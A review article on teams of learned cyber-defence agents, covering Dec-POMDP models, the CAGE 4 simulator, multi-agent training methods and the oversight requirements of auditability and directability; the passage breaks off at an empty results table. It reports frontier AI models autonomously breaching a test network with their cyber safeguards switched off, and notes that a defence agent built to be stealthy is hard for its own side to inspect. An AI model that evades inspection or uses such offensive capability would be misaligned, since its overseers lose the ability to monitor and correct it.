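# Learned Teams of Cyber-Defence Agents: Combining Autonomy with Explainability, Security and Defence Protocols

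## Autonomous network defence and how a team of agents is modelled

In autonomous cyber defence, software protects computer networks by choosing and carrying out defensive actions itself, at the speed of the attack. The software is made up of agents, which are programs that each observe part of a network and choose actions to take on it. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, distinguished autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to them), and found that researchers had largely neglected action. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, is now the main way to build agents that act. It is still a research method, and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no production network where a policy learned this way decides the response.

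### How an intrusion moves and what a defender can do about it

Intruders usually break into a machine exposed to the internet and then move through the network towards something valuable, which security staff call lateral movement. At one US federal agency, attackers moved from a GeoServer (a server that publishes map data) to a web server and then to a database server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals*. On each machine they installed, or tried to install, web shells, which are scripts that let an outsider run commands through a web server. They got passwords mainly by brute-force guessing. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks. Staff at the federal agency had missed an alert from a GeoServer.

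Analysts can easily miss an alert. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years from a real security operations centre (SOC), the staff and tools that watch an organisation's network and respond to incidents. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of alerts were related to a successful attack, and 27% came from failed attempts. The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, where the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

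So a defender mostly acts on weak evidence and has only a few actions to choose from. The list below comes from the documentation for TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* (CAGE 4), a public simulator and contest for defending agents. Durations are in simulated time steps.

| Action | Effect | Steps | Price if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Collects more information about suspicious files on one machine | 2 | The agent's time |
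| Remove | Tries to stop the processes that monitoring has flagged as malicious | 3 | The agent's time, and in a real company an analyst's time to review the action |
| Restore | Rebuilds a machine from a clean copy | 5 | The machine's user cannot work until the rebuild ends |
| BlockTraffic | Cuts traffic to and from a zone of the network | 1 | Users lose the services on the other side until the agent allows traffic again |
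| DeployDecoy | Sets up a fake service on a machine | 2 | The agent's time |

The time an action takes matters because an agent cannot cancel it once it has begun, and no one can respond in that agent's part of the network until it finishes. Decoys provide unusually clear evidence because ordinary users never touch them, so any access means an intruder. Remove is less disruptive than Restore but works only on what monitoring has already flagged, so an intruder who has raised no alert may well survive it.

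Defensive actions have more drawbacks on a real network than in a simulator. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) points out that rebuilding a machine takes it offline for several minutes, and that repeated rebuilds can make an organisation miss the recovery times it has promised its customers. Firewall changes normally need approval and leave an audit trail. Responses without clear evidence also reduce operators' trust in the system, which matters if they can switch it off.

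### Playbooks, learned policies and language models

Much of this response is already automated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes platforms that apply predefined playbooks, which are sequences of response steps triggered by a specific event. A playbook might, for example, isolate the machine the event came from. The Centre regards these platforms as a complement to human responders, not a replacement. Rice and colleagues note that some playbooks in production isolate or rebuild a machine with no person in the loop. A playbook is predictable, and its owner can read it before it runs, but it can only handle events that somebody has foreseen and written a response for.

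A learned policy fills the same slot with a function that comes out of training. The policy takes in what the agent observes and returns an action, and no person has written the individual rules. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, see the advantage in exactly this independence from human knowledge, since attackers often exploit the assumptions that people made when they designed a system. (The independence is only partial. People still build the simulator and choose the rewards, and their assumptions get in that way.)

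A language-model agent uses a model already trained on a large amount of text. A developer gives the model a description of the situation on the network and lets it choose the next action. The model's knowledge of attacks comes from what people have written about them, and it may need no practice on the network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) puts such agents into CAGE 4. One team can contain both learned policies and language models, and a hand-written rule can overrule either.

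### Reinforcement learning, and why one agent is not enough

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a new observation and a numerical reward, and repeats this until the practice run, or episode, ends. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of $G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, the sum of all future rewards $r$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. Nobody labels the right action at each step, so if a Restore at step 40 prevents a disaster at step 90, the agent has to learn that connection from the rewards alone. People choose the rewards. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scheme: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Because the agent learns from its mistakes, it practises in a simulator and not on a live network.

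One agent could in principle run the whole defence, but one difficulty is the number of actions it would have to choose from. Silva counts up to 242 possible actions for a single defender in CAGE 4, so a single controller choosing for all five defenders at once would face up to $242^5$ combinations, about 830 billion. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the computation that a single learner needs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, who organised CAGE 4, explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they built it around a team because single agents, though they had worked, did not scale to large company networks.

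The other reason is how networks are built. Their owners divide them into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and those divisions also separate a central controller from the machines it would control. Links may have little bandwidth or fail during an incident. In CAGE 4, one agent can send another eight bits per message, while even the smallest observation an agent receives has 92 entries. A controller could not collect the full picture through such a channel, so each agent has to decide using the information it has locally.

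### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, arrive at it by starting from a game in which several players each see part of the situation, and then requiring that all of them receive an identical reward. Written out, it is a tuple

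$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

and in a network its elements are as follows.

- $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of defending agents.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is the full condition of the network: which machines hold an intruder and with what privileges, what the firewalls block, where the decoys are, and how many steps each unfinished Restore still needs. No agent observes it.
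- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One choice from each agent makes up the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after joint action $a$. The habits of users and the moves of the attacker are in here, along with the effects of the defenders' own actions.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, one number per step for the whole team.
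- $\Omega_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, such as alerts from its own segment and messages from other agents.
- $O(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability of each combination of observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$. False alerts and missed intrusions enter the model at this point.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ that together maximise $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\big]$ over an episode of $T$ steps, where each policy uses only what its own agent has observed. Landolt and colleagues give the example of distributed intrusion detection, in which each agent monitors a different part of the network and the agents have to recognise an attack even though each sees only a fragment of it.

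Two features of this model cause trouble in practice. First, the shared reward does not show which agents earned it. When the team loses ten points, every agent loses them, including those that acted well. Second, the model treats the attacker as part of $P$ rather than as a player. This is valid only while the attacker's way of choosing moves stays fixed. An attacker that studies the defenders and changes its behaviour has its own aims and rewards, and the right model is then the more general partially observable Markov game, in which players may have different goals.

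### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) is a series of contests that began in 2021 under TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The fourth contest ran from February to May 2024 and is still the usual test for teams of defending agents. By convention, the defenders are called blue, the attackers red and the ordinary users green.

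The contest runs on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. According to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), CybORG represents a network as a finite set of states that change in discrete steps. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and effects, such as creating a file or breaking a connection. Each agent receives only the data it could plausibly have collected with its tools. Researchers can then test a trained agent in an emulator, which replaces the abstract states with virtual machines.

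The CAGE 4 scenario is set on a military base that operates drones. Two deployed networks, A and B, each contain a restricted zone and an operational zone. A headquarters network has three zones, and a contractor network connects to the base over the internet. Four of the five blue agents each guard one deployed zone, and the fifth guards all of headquarters. No agent defends the contractor network, where the attack starts and where red always keeps a foothold. Every zone has between one and six servers and between three and ten user machines. These numbers change between episodes, so a policy cannot rely on memorising one layout.

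An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. In the first, all missions have the same low priority. In the second, mission A is active, Operational Zone A disconnects from every other network, and Restricted Zone A connects only to headquarters. In the third, the same happens for mission B and its zones. Some blue agents can exchange their eight-bit messages regardless of what the firewalls block.

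The team starts each episode at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when a user cannot work or cannot reach a service, when a user reaches a compromised service, and when red carries out Impact, the action that stops an operational service. The simulator also deducts a point for every Restore, a penalty that Rice and colleagues found missing from the published reward tables. The other penalties depend on the phase. In Operational Zone A, the team loses 1 point for a user's failed attempt to work or a red Impact in the first phase, and 10 points for either while mission A is active. Suppose an agent restores a healthy machine in that zone, and its user tries to work during two of the five steps the Restore takes. The team loses 2 points in the first phase or 20 during the mission, plus the point deducted for the Restore. Because the penalty for an Impact is also ten times larger during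 the mission, the agent cannot avoid the larger penalties by acting less.

Each user action has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, the official tutorial, shows a sample step in which 29 of 48 users were active. At that rate, the network would produce about 145 false alerts in an episode. Users also occasionally open a phishing email, which can put a new red agent in a previously clean zone.

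The red agent in the official evaluation is scripted but chooses its actions at random. It records whether each machine it knows of is merely known, scanned, entered as an ordinary user, or held as administrator ("root"), then draws its next action from fixed probabilities. For a scanned machine in a part of the network it has not yet searched, it has a 50% chance of trying to break in, a 25% chance of looking for more machines and a 25% chance of checking for decoys. A fast scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. In the tutorial's sample run, red spends most of its first 17 steps searching and scanning the contractor network, then breaks into one machine, becomes administrator and carries out Impact. Blue can set red back by rebuilding a machine, but red's probabilities never change, which is why a Dec-POMDP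 fits CAGE 4.

Silva models it as one, with $n = 5$, $T = 500$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Each observation is a list of 210 numbers. The first gives the mission phase, and nearly all the rest are yes-or-no entries: which zones the firewall blocks, which it should block, whether each machine has had a suspicious process or connection, and the messages from the other four agents. No entry shows whether a machine is actually compromised. The agents that guard a single zone use only 92 entries, and the rest are filled with zeros.

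### Two copies of a database

An invented case, small enough to work by hand, has the same structure. Two agents each guard one copy of a database. Each agent sees whether there is an alert on its own copy, and then either waits or restores it. A Restore costs 2, whether or not there was an intruder, and always removes one if there was. An intrusion that nobody treats costs 10. If both agents restore at once, both copies are offline and nobody can use the database, which costs a further 20. The team's reward is minus the total:

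$$R = -\big(2 \times \text{Restores} + 10 \times \text{untreated intrusions} + 20 \times [\text{both restore}]\big)$$

where the last bracket is 1 if both agents restore and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that one agent acts alone, and let $p$ be the probability that its copy holds an intruder, given everything it has observed. Restoring always carries a penalty of 2. Waiting carries a penalty of 10 with probability $p$, so $10p$ on average. Restoring is therefore better when $10p > 2$, or $p > 0.2$. The agent should restore at $p = 0.5$, where the average penalty for waiting is 5, and wait at $p = 0.1$, where it is 1.

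Given the alerts that Yang and colleagues counted, a single alert alone would put $p$ near 0.0001. Waiting would then incur an average penalty of 0.001, two thousand times smaller than the penalty for a Restore. The agent therefore needs better evidence before it rebuilds anything, which Analyse and decoys are meant to provide.

The 2/10 rule leaves out the penalty of 20 because an agent on its own cannot incur it. But if two agents both have good reason to put $p$ above 2/10 and both follow the rule, the team's penalties total 2 + 2 + 20 = 24, more than the 20 it would have incurred for leaving two real intrusions alone.

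## Why network defence needs robust, secure and explainable agents

In the database example, each agent restores its copy when it estimates the probability of an intruder to be above 0.2. This works well against an attacker who ignores the rule, but an intruder who has worked it out could move slowly enough to keep the estimate at or below 0.15. The agent would then keep waiting, and the intruder would stay. An attacker could also set off convincing false alerts on both copies without breaking into either. Both agents would restore, the team would lose 24 points, and the database would go offline. The owner would then have to tell customers what happened, but the agents' reasons may amount to several thousand numbers learned in training.

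A robust agent keeps performing well when the network, the data or the attacker differ from those in training. The slow intruder defeats an agent that lacks this robustness. A secure agent resists deliberate manipulation of its inputs, training, messages or access rights, and the false alerts exploit a gap in that resistance. An agent is explainable if people can find out why it acted. The owner needs an explanation after the outage, and probably also wanted the agent to be explainable before entrusting the database to it.

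### Where the requirements come from

An attacker can probe a trained policy repeatedly and keep whatever works, while the policy stays fixed. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues described agents so closely fitted to one scenario that they struggled when the attacker's tactics or the simulated network changed slightly. Long training makes this worse because a company network and the threats to it can change substantially in the meantime. An agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2, for example, needed ten months of training.

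The agent is also a target. To rebuild machines and block traffic, it needs administrator rights across its part of the network, so an intruder who takes control of it gains those rights too. Information Security Buzz reports that guidance from the UK and four allied governments warns about such over-privileged agents. If the agent runs on the routers and computers it defends, Lohn and colleagues expect attackers to steal and reverse-engineer it easily, after which they could practise against their own copy. Running it in a separate data centre protects it better, but gives attackers more chances to interfere with the traffic between it and the machines it defends.

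Agents need to explain their actions because a person is accountable for them. Lohn and colleagues point out that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. A learned agent may also use tactics that people do not understand, and a manager who cannot follow the reason for a firewall change has little basis for authorising it. After an incident, the owner may have to show that the response was lawful and proportionate, which requires a record of the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

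### From NATO's agents to Cyber Shield

Military researchers took up these problems early because administrators cannot reach some military machines. In 2016 NATO set up a research group, IST-152, to speed up the development of defensive agents for military networks. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) considers isolated vehicles, sensors and weapons, which human operators cannot easily get to and cannot defend quickly enough when they are attacked.

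The group produced a reference architecture, a general design for builders to follow, for what it called an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) starts from the assumption that enemy malware will get into friendly networks. The AICA is a mobile agent that hunts the malware there, largely on its own. In a passage that Lohn and colleagues quote, the group requires the agent to learn by itself, because enemy malware keeps changing, and to be stealthy, because the malware will try to find and destroy it. Theron and colleagues also discuss whole teams of these agents. (Stealth sits awkwardly with oversight. An agent that hides well from malware may be hard for its own side to inspect.)

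Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, industry and academia, and drew up six requirements for a system that people could trust. Two are forms of robustness: adaptability to new threats, and transferability to real networks that differ from the training environment. Security means that nobody can leak, steal or compromise the agents. The other three help the owner oversee the system. Auditability requires logs of each decision and its rationale, observability requires enough current data to see what the system is doing, and directability requires a way to redirect the system or shut it down. Explanations alone are not enough, because an owner who understands why an agent is making a mistake still needs a way to stop it.

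In July 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published plans to build such agents at national scale, in a project called Cyber Shield. Red agents would search for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against threats in real time. Both would work for the defenders, unlike the red agents in CAGE 4. The NCSC wants these agents because AI has made attacks faster. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that AI lets attackers do in minutes what once took weeks.

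Two of the programme's six functions closely match the requirements above. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the NCSC wants AI that is reliable and explainable enough for system owners to authorise it to make significant changes in real time, and agents that can identify, trust and communicate with one another while each stays under its own organisation's authority. The other functions are finding and fixing vulnerabilities automatically, sharing threat information between organisations, scanning important British networks, and blocking malicious domains nationwide. Much of this is still a plan. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous fixing does not, and that the NCSC gave no timeline.

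Practitioners welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations were ready for it. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio argues that old infrastructure and slow patching will keep defence slower than machine speed. Adjej also asks how the programme will handle identity and data quality, since agents built on weak foundations could amplify the weaknesses. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on everything a national scanner finds. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) at CybaVerse, mostly finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfigured systems, and says sophisticated AI attacks are not usually the cause of today's breaches.

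The GeoServer intrusion fits Jepson's description: the attackers guessed passwords and the defenders missed an alert. Better agents would not have fixed the passwords, but an agent that acted on the alert might have shortened the three-week intrusion. Pete Luban of AttackIQ shares the worry about basic weaknesses, but adds that security teams cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting.

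### The case for speed

Detecting an attack quickly helps little if nobody acts on it. Just before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Lohn and colleagues recount that engineers had analysed it and provided detection signatures within hours. But it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

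Since then, AI models have learned to carry out whole intrusions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help.

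The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
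| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the attacker. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model extra access, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The test therefore doesn't show how often an active defender, human or software, would have caught the intrusion. Fifteen hours is also long enough for analysts to step in if they notice the attack. The GeoServer intruders had three weeks, long enough for more than thirty such attacks in a row.

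The price may matter more than the hours. At roughly $168 an attempt, attacking a hundred networks would cost about $17,000. An attacker could run those attempts in parallel, and no company can hire analysts nearly that quickly.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects to the idea that defenders must fight AI with AI, and points out that attacks ran at machine speed long before attackers used AI. The WannaCry ransomware used a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol to spread by itself within and between networks, and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. This is a fair objection to justifying AI defence by speed alone. But WannaCry spread the same way everywhere, so a patch for that one flaw, or a playbook that blocked file sharing, could stop it. The models in Zero Energy worked out a route through the particular network they faced. A response to that is harder to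 write in advance, which is a better argument for agents that can adapt than for agents that are merely fast.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) argues that even if AI makes attackers much faster, it will not help defenders equally. Dave Chismon, the NCSC architecture chief who wrote it, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

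*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because success is hard to measure and the possible harm is large. An attacker knows an attack has worked when the malware makes contact from inside the target, and automated tools do well with such clear signals. Defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may have no further consequences, but a defender's mistakes affect live systems. A bad patch can take down the staff's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

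The missing success signal is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which cannot train without a reward. CAGE 4 can deduct points when a user reaches a compromised service because the simulator records which services are compromised. Nobody has such a record for a real network, so a week without alerts may mean that the defence worked or that it missed an intruder.

Many obstacles to better defence are also organisational. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the NCSC post, lists getting money to replace an old server, scheduling downtime for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. An agent could make the firewall change in a second, but it might still have to wait a month for approval.

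Chismon does allow automation where the risk is low, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. The post lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Of the actions in CAGE 4, setting up a decoy looks safe on all five. Blocking traffic is easy to reverse but affects a whole zone. Restore affects only one machine, but on a real computer it may destroy whatever the user has saved since the clean copy was made. An owner therefore has to weigh the factors against each other.

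Chismon's claim that a "human has to weigh each action" seems too strong for setting up a decoy, and some companies already let playbooks isolate machines unattended. The claim is much more convincing for actions that could stop a business. Chismon acknowledges that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield.

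### Where the requirements conflict

Rules protect the owner, but they can also slow adaptation. Lohn and colleagues warn that agents with narrow goals will struggle to find the new strategies that make reinforcement learning attractive. Too much freedom is also a problem, because an agent told only to keep malware off every system could succeed by switching them all off. Attackers can exploit even a sensible rule. If agents may restore each machine only once a day, an attacker who knows this can break in again straight after the restore and stay until midnight.

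An agent that must wait for approval at every step loses its speed advantage. How much this matters depends on the attack. If each approval took 15 minutes, a defender could ask for dozens during a 15-hour intrusion, but a wiper that finishes in 10 minutes would not leave time for one. Lohn and colleagues also note that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection, so people can still make some of the decisions.

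Explanations can help an attacker as well as the owner. A useful log entry for the database agent would give its estimate of $p$, the alerts behind it and the threshold of 0.2. An intruder who reads that entry learns how much to limit their activity to keep the estimate below the threshold. The owner could store the logs more securely or make them vaguer, but vaguer logs are less useful to the people who check the agent's work.

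Messages between agents carry a similar risk. In the database example, an agent could send one bit meaning "I am restoring" so that the other agent waits its turn. If the delay did no harm, the penalty for dealing with two real intrusions would then fall from 24 points to 4. But an intruder who could forge that bit could keep an agent waiting indefinitely while its copy stayed compromised, for a penalty of 10 points. An intruder who could only read the messages would still learn when the team had noticed something.

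## How defending agents learn to act together and send messages

Suppose that each of the two agents guarding the database now puts the probability of an intruder on its own copy at 0.4. Acting alone, each should restore, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.2. For the team, the average penalties are as follows:

| | Agent B waits | Agent B restores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A waits | 8 | 6 |
| Agent A restores | 6 | 24 |

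If both agents wait, the team has a 40% chance of losing 10 points for each copy, which averages 4 per copy and 8 in total. If one restores, the team loses 2 for the Restore and an average of 4 for the untreated copy, or 6 in total. So the team does best when exactly one agent acts. It can be either agent, but they have to agree on which. Two agents with the same policy and the same evidence can't do this if the policy always gives the same answer, because both will choose the same action. Choosing at random barely helps. If each restores with probability $q$, the average penalty is $20q^2 - 4q + 8$, which is lowest at $q = 0.1$, where it is 7.8.

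The owner could settle this with a rule such as "A goes first". Agents that learn have to arrive at such an arrangement from the rewards alone.

### Training each agent separately

A common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. In independent PPO, or IPPO, every agent runs the algorithm for itself and treats its teammates as part of the network. Each agent has two neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in an observation and returns a probability for each action. The critic predicts, from the same observation, how much reward the team will collect from then on. Training repeats four steps:

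1. The agents play a batch of episodes and record every observation, action and reward.
2. For each decision, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. In its simplest form this is $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V_i(o_{i,t})$, where $V_i$ is the critic of agent $i$.
3. The algorithm adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
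4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error $(G_t - V_i(o_{i,t}))^2$.

In the third step, each actor maximises

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no extra reward for raising a successful action's probability by more than 20% in one round, which limits how much a single lucky batch can change the policy.

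IPPO's weakness is that each agent's teammates keep changing. In the database example, if B restores with probability $q$, then A loses an average of $6 + 18q$ by restoring and $8 - 2q$ by waiting, so restoring is better only when $q$ is below 0.1. Early in training, both agents act roughly at random, so $q$ is near 0.5. A then loses an average of 15 by restoring and 7 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both learn to wait. Once each restores less than 10% of the time, restoring becomes the better choice for both, and both start to restore more often. In a game this small, chance differences eventually lead one agent to restore more often than the other, whose best response is then to wait, and the two settle into fixed roles. With five agents and hundreds of actions, there is no guarantee that they will settle on a good arrangement.

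### Crediting one agent for a team result

The shared reward adds a second difficulty. Suppose B always waits and A restores half the time. A's critic receives only A's copy as input, so it predicts the overall average, −7. When A restores, the team gets −2 if B's copy is clean and −12 if it holds an intruder. The advantage of A's Restore is +5 or −5, depending on a machine that A does not observe or control. Over many episodes the advantage averages +1, which correctly favours restoring, but the noise is five times larger than this average.

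Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) deals with this by giving the team a shared critic, which receives all the agents' observations or even the true state of the simulated network. Each actor maximises the same objective as before, with the advantage now computed as $G_t - V(s_t)$. In the example, suppose the shared critic's input includes whether B's copy holds an intruder. The critic predicts −13 if it does and −3 if it doesn't, so A's Restore has an advantage of +1 in both cases. Each actor still uses only its own observations, so the team can discard the critic after training and each agent can run in its own part of the network.

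On CAGE 4, however, a shared critic did worse than separate ones. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, tested a close relative of MAPPO whose critic saw the true state and every agent's action. It scored higher than IPPO during training, but over 100 test episodes it averaged −245.66, against −179.80 for IPPO. Singh and colleagues suggest that the individual actors could not use the information available to the critic. Luck may also have played a part, since Rice and colleagues found that three training runs of one CAGE 4 defender differed by up to 127 points.

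QMIX, another widely used method, has each agent estimate a value for each of its own actions. A mixing network combines these into a value for the whole team, under the constraint that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action. This constraint is a poor fit for the database example, because QMIX can only give A one ranking of restoring and waiting, whatever B does. For A, restoring is better than waiting if B waits, but much worse if B restores.

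### Splitting the job into investigating and recovering

A policy is also easier to learn if it has fewer actions to choose from at once. Hierarchical defenders split the decision between a master policy, which picks the kind of task, and a sub-policy for that task, which picks the action and the machine. This approach did well in the earlier, single-defender contests. The winner of the first CAGE challenge trained one policy against each of two attackers and a third policy to choose between those two policies, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) compared the entries in the second challenge and found that hierarchical learners were the most capable class.

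Singh and colleagues brought this design to CAGE 4 under the name H-MARL. Each agent has an Investigate sub-policy, which can use Analyse and DeployDecoy, and a Recover sub-policy, which can use Remove and Restore. At each step the master chooses a task $c_t$ from the history $h_t$ of what the agent has observed, and the sub-policy $\psi_{c_t}$ chooses the action:

$$c_t \sim \pi_m(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \psi_{c_t}\big(f_{c_t}(h_t)\big)$$

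The filter $f_{c_t}$ passes on only the information relevant to the task. For example, Recover receives indicators of compromise (signs of an intrusion, such as a malicious file) but not every suspicious event.

Training both levels at once creates another credit problem, inside a single agent. If the Recover sub-policy is still bad at picking machines, the master learns to avoid recovering, even when it is the right task. Singh and colleagues therefore trained in two phases. They first trained the sub-policies with a hand-written rule in place of the master, which chose to recover if there was an indicator of compromise and to investigate otherwise. They then froze the sub-policies and trained a master to choose between them.

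H-MARL Expert, which keeps the one-line hand-written rule throughout, scored −129.53. H-MARL Meta, which replaces the rule with a learned master, scored −181.62. That is 52 points lower and about the same as plain IPPO, though the master trained three to five times faster than a single policy from scratch. H-MARL Collective, which learned everything at once, scored −237.61.

The learned master did better when the right rule was less obvious. Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy for blocking traffic, which can stop an intruder from spreading but also cuts off users. When there was no indicator of compromise, their rule randomly chose Investigate 75% of the time and traffic control 25%. H-MARL Expert became unstable under this rule, while H-MARL Meta quickly reached a steady level. But a random rule is a weak baseline, and a security engineer could probably write a better one.

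H-MARL Meta also targeted its recoveries more accurately than IPPO, though the reward hardly reflects this. With Meta, 61% of recoveries were on machines that held an intruder, compared with 27% for IPPO and 73% for Expert. The difference would matter to a company whose staff can't use their computers during each rebuild.

### Reading the network as a graph

Most learned policies take in the network as a list of numbers, with a fixed place for each machine. If the machines change order or a new one arrives, the numbers no longer match the layout the policy was trained on. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid this by giving the policy a graph with machines as nodes and the connections between them as edges. KEEP, their entry in the CAGE 4 contest, was the best learned one.

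KEEP describes each machine $v$ by a vector $h_v$, which starts out as the machine's own features. A graph neural network then updates it by averaging over the machine and its neighbours:

$$h_v' = \sigma\big(W \cdot \mathrm{mean}\{h_u : u = v \text{ or } u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\} + b\big)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, the same for every machine, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After two such updates, each vector reflects everything up to two connections away. An extra vector summarises the whole observed network, so that the policy can weigh a problem here against a problem further off.

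One small network then turns each machine's vector into scores for the four actions an agent can take on it. Another combines the vectors of two zones to score blocking or allowing traffic between them. The agent converts all the scores into probabilities and picks an action at random according to them. A new machine adds four more scores, so the policy can run on a network of a different size without retraining. This matters in CAGE 4, where the number of machines changes between episodes. According to King and colleagues, the organisers thought the other learned entries were mainly held back by their failure to adapt to these changes.

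King and colleagues trained KEEP's five agents independently, but the agents still specialised. The agent with the largest area to defend learned to use Analyse often, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules.

KEEP's training also shows how hard it is to assign credit over time. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's training code skips the steps when an agent is busy with a Restore or another long action. The code adds the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision, so a Restore's early results are credited to whatever the agent does next. They retrained KEEP four times this way and four times with every step recorded separately. Recording every step did better after 100 updates in every pair of runs and worse at 200, 300 and 400. It also changed several things at once, including how often training penalised pointless Restores, and the experiment did not separate their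 effects.

### Why hand-written rules won the contest

Heuristic defenders took the top four of fourteen places in CAGE 4, and KEEP came fifth. The table also includes H-MARL, which came after the contest; the two single-policy baselines that Singh and colleagues trained; and ACDZero, a 2026 defender that searches ahead through possible moves and whose score Rice and colleagues report.

| Defender | How it chooses | Mean score | Spread |
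|---|---|---|---|
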